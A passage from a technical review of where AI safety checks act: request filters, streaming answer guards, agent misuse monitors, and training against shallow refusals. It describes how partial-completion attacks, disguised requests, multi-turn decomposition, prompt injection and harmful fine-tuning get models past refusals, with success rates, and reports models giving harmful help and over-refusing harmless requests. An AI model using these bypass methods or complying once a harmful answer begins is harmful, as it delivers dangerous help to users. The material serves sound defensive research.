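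Anthropic's pricing is indirect evidence of where the filters are most reliable. The company charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, to deter attackers from probing its safeguards on a large scale. It does so only in categories where it has measured few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

### How a refusal partway through reaches the user

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer midway, the developer's software receives a normal response rather than an error. The stop reason, "refusal", usually comes with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The developer should discard the partial text. Anthropic also says that refusals will continue unless the software removes or rephrases the offending turn.

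If a substitute model takes over during a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays, and a marker in the response shows where the substitute's text begins. If the developer asked for the answer in one piece, the system discards the first model's partial text and the substitute starts over.

OpenAI's signals depend on the kind of check and the customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the error can apply to a single request and arrive in the middle of a stream. More generally, a response can end with the status "incomplete", and the reasons OpenAI lists include a content filter and reaching the maximum length. Software that doesn't check the reason could treat a blocked answer as one that reached the maximum length.

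## Whether the harm can be read from the request

A check made before the answer is limited by the evidence in the request, but sometimes that evidence is enough. Any useful answer to a request for child sexual abuse material would do harm, so letting the model write one would add no useful evidence. The policies behind *HaloGuard 1.0* reflect this by counting only a narrow range of requests related to abuse material or to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as harmless. The range is broader for drugs and fraud, and the verdict depends heavily on context for self-harm and hate speech.

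Dual-use requests are harder because, in OpenAI's definition, the user's intent is unclear. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained to detect clues to intent using pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary. For example, a question about accelerants and ignition points might come from an arsonist or a fire investigator, and the training data cover both. Almost half of the guard's 1.26 million prompts are harmless ones close to the edge of a policy. This training helps when the wording reveals the user's purpose, but a student and a bomb-maker could phrase the question about igniting a firework display identically, and a guard that reads only the request must give both the same score.

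### Harmless requests whose answers go wrong

In other cases the user means no harm, but the answer causes it. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study answers that flatter the user, present the model as a person or offer it as a replacement for human company. They searched WildChat for opening messages that had led ChatGPT to answer in these ways, kept 322, and added 647 rewritten variants. They then tested 26 models on all 969 messages, checking each answer against the rules it was likely to break.

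Grok-3, a model from xAI, failed 67.3% of the checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Both models received the same messages, so a guard that read only the message could not have predicted which answers would go wrong. A probe on the model's activations might have done better. Refusing would also have been the wrong remedy, since most of these users wanted ordinary conversation. The researchers chose the messages because answers to them had gone wrong before, so the rates are a poor measure of how often the models fail in everyday use.

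### The matched-pair test

A guard that reads answers can still end up judging the request. Lenin and colleagues found this while building their streaming guard, HaloGuard 2.0. At each new token, it reads the request and the answer so far and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. It flags the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row.

To find out what the guard was using, the researchers wrote 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and leaves the safe one alone. A first version, trained on conventional data, gave these results:

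| Answers the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

This guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, and Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was basing its verdicts on the request, which both answers shared. That is mostly right, but the answers had some effect too. The guard separated the other 46 pairs and got none of them backwards. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards, so about half of the pairs separated that way would be backwards.

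The timing of the alarms supports the same conclusion. On the harmful answers, the guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. Forecasting guards such as StreamGuard are designed to raise alarms early, but this guard's early alarms were a problem because it raised so many on the safe answers too. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, when there was almost no answer to judge.

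### Why the guard judged the request, and the attempt to correct it

The cause was in the training data. Of the 144,721 harmful answers, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. The harmful answers came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to comply from the first word. The guard therefore had to learn to label the first token harmful, when it had little information besides the request. The data also included 94,455 refusals, so judging by the request would have produced some errors in training, but it evidently worked well enough that the guard came to rely on it.

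The researchers first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They then built a corrective set of 106,043 answers in which every safe answer is paired with a harmful one, written for the same request with similar vocabulary and length. Just over half of the harmful answers open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A model wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the researchers knew exactly where the harm began.

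The twins in each matched pair also had to come from the same model. When an early version used different models, the guard's score on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points, so it had probably learned in part to tell the two models' writing apart.

The final step was to train a copy of the guard on the corrective set and average its weights with those of the original. The table compares the first version with the released one on the six public test sets, which contain 12,347 answers.

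| Measure | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| False positives | 1,465 | 912 |
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.5% |

F1 rose most on the two test sets made up largely of safe answers to harmful-sounding requests, where a guard that judges the request should do worst. On one of them, WildGuardTest, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the share of harmful answers missed rose from 28.7% to 30.1%. The researchers kept the test answers out of training, but they designed the corrective data partly around the guard's mistakes on these six test sets, so the improvement may be smaller on other text.

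Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the released guard, so it isn't clear how far they corrected the habit. The closest evidence is from an earlier round of the same work, in which the averaged model had a recall of 47.6% on harm that begins partway through an answer, compared with 72.6% for the corrective model alone. The averaged model's F1 was higher, at 81.0 against 76.3. Averaging therefore seems to restore some of the old behaviour, which raises scores on the usual test sets.

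### Where the harm begins in test answers

The first version had an F1 of 72.8 but handled fewer than one matched pair in seven correctly. Ordinary test sets can miss this problem because many of their harmful answers are harmful from the start. Kavumba and colleagues point out that the marked harm falls in the first sentence of 91% of the 813 answers in their timing test, so a guard has to read further in only about 73.

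How the set was made may have added to the imbalance. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team discarded answers when annotators disagreed about where the harm began. Annotators are most likely to disagree about answers that become harmful gradually, so this step may have removed some of the most useful cases.

According to the same report, models with safety training rarely produce harmful answers, so the team used models without it to write harmful examples for training. Those models may fail differently from a deployed assistant. An assistant trained to be careful might more often open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, as in the poaching answer described earlier. If so, current test sets contain too few answers of this kind, which matter most here.

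Early decisions look better than they should when harm is present from the first sentence, because a check that stops there has nearly all the evidence it needs and a check that keeps reading has little chance to do better. Showing a difference between the two requires answers that change direction partway through.

### Why requests look easier to classify

Guards usually score higher on requests than on answers. The first three rows of the table compare HaloGuard 1.0 on requests with HaloGuard 2.0 on answers, at the same model size. The last row gives StreamGuard's averages over seven sets of requests and six sets of answers.

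| Test | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 71.9 |
| StreamGuard 8B, averages | 88.2 | 81.9 |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't show that requests are the better place to decide. Under Qwen3Guard's policy, a request is unsafe if it raises a harmful topic or is meant to draw out an unsafe answer or to override the model's instructions. An answer is unsafe if it delivers harmful information or advice. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model refuses, the request is therefore unsafe but the answer is safe. A high score on requests means that the guard's labels match the annotators' labels for what the user asked for, which is only part of what an operator needs to know.

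A guard that correctly labelled every request in FineHarm, the dataset described earlier, would have an F1 of 100 on requests. If the operator used those labels to decide which answers to block, precision would be 67.5%, recall 98.8% and F1 about 80. Recall would be lower on a dataset where harmful answers to harmless requests were more common, because FineHarm contains so few of them.

The guard's F1 on WildGuardTest is also lower because only 16.7% of the answers are harmful. If half were harmful, and the guard's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its F1 would be about 80 instead of 71.9.

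Answers may be harder to judge than requests, since the line between an overview and a usable procedure is often unclear. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. A fair comparison would have to score checks on requests and checks on answers by the same outcome, such as what the user sees.

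### Harm spread over several turns

A user can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of messages, none of which reveals much alone. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) put 132 harmful goals to three models in two ways. Either a single message stated the whole goal, or a language model playing the user worked towards it over several turns. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help.

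| Model | Whole goal in one message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

The researchers chose goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, so the gap would be smaller for simpler goals. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Still, a model that refuses almost every openly harmful request can be much less reliable when the purpose is revealed gradually.

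In a conversation, the request can include everything said so far, so this may not count against deciding from it. By the fifth message, a check made before the model answers can read four earlier answers as well as everything the user has written. Guo and colleagues gave each guard that full history and compared two versions, one that checked only before each answer and one that also read the new answer. When a guard flagged something, the system warned the model instead of blocking the exchange. They also tested their own monitor, TrajSafe, which acts before each answer and can let the model continue, have it ask about the user's purpose, steer it towards something safer or tell it to refuse.

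| Model and safeguard | Harmful goals that got harmful help | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safeguard | 86.36% | 8.90% |
| with gpt-oss-safeguard, before the answer only | 29.55% | 55.48% |
| with gpt-oss-safeguard, reading the answer too | 37.12% | 32.19% |
| with TrajSafe | 9.85% | 11.64% |
| GPT-5-mini, no safeguard | 14.39% | 12.33% |
| with gpt-oss-safeguard, before the answer only | 6.06% | 53.42% |
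| with gpt-oss-safeguard, reading the answer too | 11.36% | 17.12% |
| with TrajSafe | 0.76% | 15.07% |

When gpt-oss-safeguard was the guard, checking only the request prevented more harm than also reading the answer, but it caused far more needless refusals. With Llama Guard 3, however, reading the answer as well prevented slightly more harm on all three models.

TrajSafe's results are good evidence for acting before the answer, provided that the system has access to the conversation and milder options than refusal. TrajSafe can let one answer through and intervene at the next, so it doesn't have to decide at the first message. The researchers trained it on scenarios like those in the test, which helped its results. On tasks adapted from a separate collection, AgentHarm, it did somewhat less well but still cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful help from 73.08% to 15.38%. All the users in these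 tests were simulated, and real users may be more inventive.

A system can also use each finished answer to help decide, before writing the next one, whether to refuse. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that scores every answer after the model has written it. One partly helpful answer is rarely a violation, but it can be a sign that the conversation is moving towards harm, so the system raises the risk score for the next turn. The model card for *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B* instead describes a fast check before a request reaches the model and a separate monitor that reads the conversation history in the background.

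Conversations can deteriorate without the user planning it. Huang and colleagues collected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one broke their rules. In their tests, newer models broke the rules more often in these conversations than on opening messages.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking steps

An agent gives a user more ways to hide a goal, because each instruction can be a small, ordinary task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors could recognise 582 harmful tasks split this way, typically into seven requests. They also tested whether the first alarm came at a useful time. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one simulated transcript, the agent commits to sending a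 phishing email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

The table shows five ways of instructing the same model, Gemma 4 26B, to act as the monitor. The researchers allowed each version to flag at most 10% of harmless tasks.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
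|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user and the tools | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The purpose of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The agent's latest action, read in context | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that a first pass has picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

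Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, which an operator might not mind. The monitors did not flag at least 90% of harmless tasks, so they were not flagging at random, and many early flags fell on preparations for the harmful act. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. If the researchers had counted those flags as on time, it would have done about as well as the monitor that judged actions in context. Stopping the agent at that message amounts to a check before generation, made at the right turn. The objection to flagging much earlier is that the agent may have done nothing wrong yet and might never do so.

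Pramod and colleagues tested that possibility with a method similar to the matched-pair test. They rewrote the endings of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most of the models tested. The monitors were reacting to the user's goal even though the agent had declined to help with it.

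In a prompt injection attack, the user's request is harmless and the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers' harmless transcripts contain the same planted instruction as the harmful ones, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks could read the whole conversation, yet its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's latest action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985.

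## Whether an early refusal holds once writing has begun

A model tends to continue an answer the way it began, so even a correct early refusal can fail if something changes the opening words. Whether the refusal holds depends on the model's ability to recognise the harm, begin by refusing, and stop after it has begun to comply. Safety training can improve one of these abilities without much changing the others.

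### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with its activations slightly later, after the markers that chat software adds to show that the assistant's turn is next. The activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the earlier point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the later one. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier point and those for other accepted requests at the later one. A model may also refuse a request that its activations mark as harmless.

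To test whether the two signals function differently, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Pushing the activations in the direction associated with harm changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a push towards refusal might favour the word "No" whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The researchers suggested, in reply to a reader who raised a similar point, that the refusal direction may mainly bring out refusal words. If so, a refusal could be easy to reverse.

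In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that several small open models still registered a request as harmful while complying with it.

A model may keep writing after it detects that it should refuse. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions. The model detected that it should refuse, but other features that favour grammatical, consistent text kept it writing until the end of the sentence, and then it refused. This is a single example, studied with a method that captures only part of the model's computation.

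### Why refusals are often shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) claim in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They named this problem shallow safety alignment, the term usually used for it.

They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then compared a safety-trained model with its untrained version at each position in those answers. If p(v) is the probability that the trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the untrained one, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

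D = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)], summed over all tokens v.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that every token either begins a refusal or doesn't. If the trained model gives refusing tokens a probability of 0.95 at the start and the untrained model gives them 0.10, the divergence D is 1.99. If those probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10 later in the answer, D is only 0.002. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models the researchers tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model behaved much like the untrained one.

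Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a refusing phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Any competent language model can continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by teaching the model only how to begin one.

The product of probabilities from the start of this report shows why that is risky. If a model begins a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 and then continues it with a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole answer with a probability of 0.0009. That probability is low only because the model rarely begins the answer, and once the opening is written, it rises to 0.9.

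Partial-completion attacks try to get past an early refusal by supplying the opening of the answer. Against the safety-trained Llama 2 model, they succeeded 42.1% of the time when they supplied five harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. A model can also start with an agreeing phrase by chance, without an attacker supplying it.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. A few steps of further training on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes came in the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues limited how much this training could change the first five tokens, the rate after the full training was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is good evidence that most of the protection depends on the opening tokens.

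The researchers blame the way models are trained. People who write example answers don't naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why a model trained on example refusals learns most from their opening tokens. Training raises the score of each token in the example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Before this training, the model may give an opening token such as "I" or "cannot" a probability of only 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95. Later in the refusal, when the next word is obvious and p is 0.97, 1 − p is only 0.03.

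The proof assumes that p approaches 1 later in the answer. In the two Llama models measured, p rose sharply after the opening, but to a value nearer 0.5 than 1, which would still leave a substantial push. The mechanism probably explains part of the concentration, and the missing training examples probably explain much of the rest.

### Training models to turn back

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases they trained the model to refuse at once, and in the other half to refuse after one to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests to keep it useful.

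The table shows how often harmful requests still got harmful answers.

| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already written | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already written | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request altered by an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older model's answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the harmful openings in the tests were much shorter than the 100 tokens that the training had covered.

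*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested recovery-trained models on much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, these models refused only about 40% of the time on average, and Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time. The original Gemma model almost never refused, so this is a large improvement, but the training seems to have moved the point of failure further into the answer without removing it. Fifty steps of further training on ordinary, harmless instructions also cut the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

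Lyu and colleagues argue that a model tends to continue whatever it has just written at any point in the answer, so depth is the wrong target. Their version of recovery training places harmful text at several random points, picks the one from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to refusing from there. This might help with the poaching answer described earlier, which opens with a proper warning and then turns harmful. A model trained to recover only near the start would be poorly prepared for it.

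But both kinds of training begin with harmful requests, so neither gives the model practice at stopping when it has begun a harmful answer to a harmless request, such as the one about pesticides.

### Reassessing the answer partway through

Zhang and colleagues look for a way to reuse a model's existing ability to refuse without changing the model. Models learn to refuse immediately after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the researchers found that inserting the marker again partway through an answer leads many models to reassess what they have written.

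The Any-Depth Alignment method has two versions. In one, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, copies the answer so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the system stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The other version skips the extra writing and applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted marker.

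The probe version refused close to 100% of the time on every open model tested, with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text already written. The version without a probe depends more on how well the developer trained the model. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with less than 25% after 100 tokens when unprotected.

The next table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the range over four sets of harmful requests. "Self-examination" uses a separate prompt to have the model classify its answer as harmful or not.

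| System | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-examination | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last column counts refusals by the model for the original and recovery-trained models, but alarms raised by the check for the other systems. The protected Gemma model would still refuse whatever the original model refuses, so over-refusal would not fall to 0.4%. But the figure shows that the probe adds very few false alarms. On seven sets of ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, it flagged between 0% and 1.8% of the questions in each set.

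Recovery training didn't make Gemma refuse more of the XSTest requests, but Zhang and colleagues report that it did increase over-refusal in Llama 2.

The probe cut the average success rate of disguised requests on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. The researchers checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if no check raised an alarm, so even a late alarm counted as a complete defence.

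*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) appears to contradict these results. It reports that a probe trained on activations from the request lost most of its accuracy once an agreeing opening was in place, and stayed only slightly better than chance after that. Zhang and colleagues found something similar at the most recent token of the answer, where harmful and harmless cases became harder to separate as the answer grew. But at the inserted marker, the cases became easier to separate. So the information about harm is probably still available to the model, but a probe has to be applied at the right position to detect it.

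The harmful text in these tests came from a model trained to misbehave, which was answering openly harmful requests. The probe could therefore do well partly by recognising the request, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. The probe improves as the answer grows, which suggests that it also uses the answer. Testing it on matched pairs like those of Lenin and colleagues would show how much.

### What the attacks do and don't discredit

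These results are strong evidence against relying on a refusal that exists only in the opening words. Such a refusal is more a habit of starting in a certain way than a decision about the request, so anything that changes the start removes it. Ordinary mistakes are as much of a problem as attacks. If the model misreads a request and begins to comply, it may be unable to switch to refusing, even when the next sentence makes the harm obvious.

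Nothing in the answer can alter an early decision made by a separate guard or probe that reads only the request and prevents the model from writing at all. Kwon makes this point but limits it to attacks on the answer, since a disguised request changes what the check reads. Doda's request probes, for example, missed many more disguised requests than plain ones.

*HARC* (2026) describes how disguising a harmful request affects the model before it writes anything. Some disguises weaken the activations associated with harm, and others weaken those associated with refusal. A probe for harm should still work against a disguise that only weakens refusal, but it may fail when the signs of harm are weak. HARC trains the model so that the two signals rise together, in the request and throughout the answer. The aim is for the model to refuse whenever it recognises harm, even partway through an answer.

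Operators can also remove the most direct route for partial-completion attacks by not letting anyone else write the start of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, doesn't accept openings supplied by developers. This restriction doesn't protect open models, which people can run on their own machines with any opening they like, and it doesn't stop disguised requests.

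*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an explicit assessment before it answers. The assessment ends in a decision that determines what kind of answer follows. The trained model differs from an untrained version throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the two gradually converge afterwards. Spreading the judgement over many tokens should make it harder to bypass than a stock apology. But the convergence also means that training has changed little about how the model writes the answer, so a wrong decision to help may go uncorrected unless another check catches it.

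An exchange classifier like the one Anthropic uses would provide that check. When a harmless request leads to a harmful answer, an early decision to help would have been reasonable, so the only protection left is the classifier or the model's own ability to stop.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model can write a word in the middle of its answer before it writes the first word. It starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank and fills in some of them, in any order, until none are left.

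In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading prediction within the first 8% of steps and near the start of the text. To separate the effects of time and position, they fixed an agreeing phrase at different places in the text before the model began writing. LLaDA's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 93.9% when the phrase was at the start and to 29.7% when it was three-quarters of the way through. Dream's rose from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1% respectively. Words fixed early in the process therefore affect these models' answers even when they appear late in the text, but they have more effect at the start.

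The models often came close to refusing before they complied. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusing word was at some step the model's top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the model wrote one in only 4.1% of cases. These predictions lasted an average of 7 steps in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones.

Wang and colleagues use this difference in a method called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which needs no extra training. For each blank near the start of the answer, the system adds up the probabilities of refusing words, R, and of agreeing words such as "certainly", C. It writes in a refusing word if, during the early steps, all of the following hold three times in a row:

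- R ≥ τ, where τ is a minimum level
- R ≥ C + δ, where δ is a safety margin
- at least one refusing word is among the model's most likely choices

Like Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of waiting for two flagged tokens, the three-step requirement filters out brief signals. Here, though, the result is a word in the answer that steers everything written around it.

| Harmful requests | LLaDA, standard | LLaDA, with the method | Dream, standard | Dream, with the method |
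|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT, disguised | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench, disguised | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |

The figures are the shares of requests that got unsafe answers. The increase for LLaDA on StrongREJECT is a single answer, so it means little. The improvements elsewhere are real, but they are modest for LLaDA, which still gave unsafe answers to a third of the disguised HarmBench requests.

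The method can only add refusals, so its effect on harmless requests matters. Accuracy on mathematics problems and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point, but neither task involves requests that sound dangerous. The minimum level is also low, at about 0.6% of the probability for LLaDA, and the researchers set it using harmless coding tasks, which are unlikely to prompt a refusal. A question about the toxicity of a pesticide might keep R above that level for three steps and lead to a refusal, even if the model would otherwise have given a safe answer.

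## What each choice blocks and what it lets through

An operator choosing between these checks needs to know how many harmful answers each one stops and how many good answers it blocks. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, ran the same conversations through a filter on the request, a filter on the finished answer, and both together, but they didn't test a streaming check.

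Their main test set has 1,250 conversations, each with one request and one answer. Trained annotators wrote the requests in English to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the rest. Annotators rated the severity of every request and answer as safe, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted medium and high as harmful. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial moderation service, set to block anything it rated medium or above.

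The second set has 5,654 requests from ToxicChat. GPT-5 wrote the answers, language models judged them, and the filter was a small model released by ToxicChat's creators.

The table gives usefulness (safe, relevant answers shown), harmful exposure (harmful answers shown) and harmless requests that end in a block, each as a share of all conversations.

| Test set | What the filter reads | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Harmless requests blocked |
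|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 conversations | Nothing (no filter) | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | Request | 47.84% | 1.28% | 3.28% |
| | Answer | 85.68% | 2.40% | 2.08% |
| | Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 5.20% |
| ToxicChat | Nothing (no filter) | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
| | Request | 84.31% | 0.28% | 1.95% |
| | Answer | 92.55% | 0.62% | 1.43% |
| | Both | 83.20% | 0.19% | 3.01% |

On the 1,250 conversations, filtering requests let through 16 harmful answers and 598 useful ones, compared with 30 and 1,071 when filtering answers. Filtering requests therefore blocked 14 more harmful answers but lost 473 more useful ones, or about 34 for each additional harmful answer blocked. On ToxicChat, it blocked 19 more harmful answers and lost 466 more useful ones, or about 25 for each.

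### How much exposure a service will accept

Hu and colleagues suggest that a service set a limit on harmful exposure and choose the most useful arrangement within that limit. They don't name a single best arrangement.

| Most useful choice | Exposure limit, 1,250 conversations | Exposure limit, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Filter answers | 2.40% or more | 0.62% or more |
| Filter requests | 1.28% to just under 2.40% | 0.28% to just under 0.62% |
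| Filter both | 0.96% to just under 1.28% | 0.19% to just under 0.28% |
| None of these is safe enough | Below 0.96% | Below 0.19% |

On the first set, a service that tightened its limit from 2.5% to 2% would lose almost half of its useful answers. The drop is so steep partly because the table includes only three settings, and adjusting the filter's threshold would give others in between.

The number of useful answers lost for each exposure prevented also depends on which filter is already in use. Adding the answer filter to an unfiltered system prevented 16 exposures and lost 104 useful answers, or about 6.5 per exposure prevented. Adding it to a system that already filtered requests prevented four more exposures and lost 25 more useful answers, about the same rate. Adding the request filter to a system that already filtered answers lost about 28 useful answers per exposure prevented. So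 a service that has already accepted the losses from filtering requests has little reason not to filter answers too.

### Which harmful answers each filter stopped

Without a filter, users would have seen 46 harmful answers. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Answer filter stopped it | Answer filter missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter stopped it | 12 | 18 |
| Request filter missed it | 4 | 12 |

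The request filter stopped 30 harmful answers when it read only the requests, but only 16 when it read the answers themselves. It was much better at judging requests. It caught 581 of the 618 harmful requests, and 93% of the requests it blocked were harmful. Of the 120 answers it blocked, 104 were harmless.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both of their filters suit short text that resembles a prompt, and that filters designed for each position might change the results. The difference could be large. The released version of HaloGuard 2.0 caught 80.5% of harmful answers in its own tests. A guard that caught the same share here would let through about nine of the 46. That is fewer than any arrangement in the study let through, though guards trained on other definitions of harm might not do as well.

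Nine of the 46 harmful answers followed harmless requests. In one case, the user wrote a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an early modern instrument of torture, and GPT-4 described how it crushed fingers and broke bones. Annotators rated the answer as medium violence, though many people would consider it history. They rated only seven of the 46 harmful answers as high severity.

The answer filter did less well on those seven cases. When the researchers counted only high-severity content as harmful and set the filter to match, it blocked 1.8% of answers but none of the seven. The request filter stopped two. Seven cases are too few to rank the filters, but they show that the answer filter can be more useful without stopping the worst content.

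### Whether a good refusal counts as useful

Most of the 473 lost answers were replies to harmful requests. The study counts a model's refusal as useful if it responds to the particular request, for example by explaining the problem and suggesting something safer, but it never counts a filter's standard block message as useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave harmless replies to 94% of the harmful requests, so a filter that blocked those requests mostly replaced harmless replies with a standard message.

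Even a perfect request filter would have scored only 49.8% at most on usefulness, because it would have blocked all 618 harmful requests and shown at most 623 useful answers. The actual filter scored 47.84%, so its low score mainly reflects the large share of harmful requests in the test set.

If we count only harmless requests, filtering answers still does better, but by a far smaller margin. The request filter blocked 41 of them and the answer filter blocked 26, so choosing the request filter meant blocking 15 more harmless requests to prevent 14 harmful exposures. On ToxicChat, it meant blocking 29 more to prevent 19.

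The better measure depends on how much a refusal helps the person who receives it. Someone who has sent an insult loses little if a standard message replaces a polite reply, but someone who mentions self-harm may lose a great deal if the message replaces an offer of support.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses a measure with the opposite bias. It mainly counts whether the system delivered any response to a harmful prompt, so a safe reply counts as a failure and a filter that blocks the request gets full credit. Adding a review of selected answers to the request filter helped only slightly when the compared systems refused equal shares of harmless prompts, and the benefit didn't appear consistently on a second set of prompts. The paper concludes that a carefully tuned request filter may be the better choice for an operator who wants a simple system.

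### What changes in ordinary traffic

Almost half of the requests in the main test set are harmful, a far larger share than a public service would normally receive. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and never to harmless ones. A request filter catches 90% of harmful requests, including 90% of those the model would have answered harmfully, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

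| | Test set, half harmful | Ordinary traffic, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
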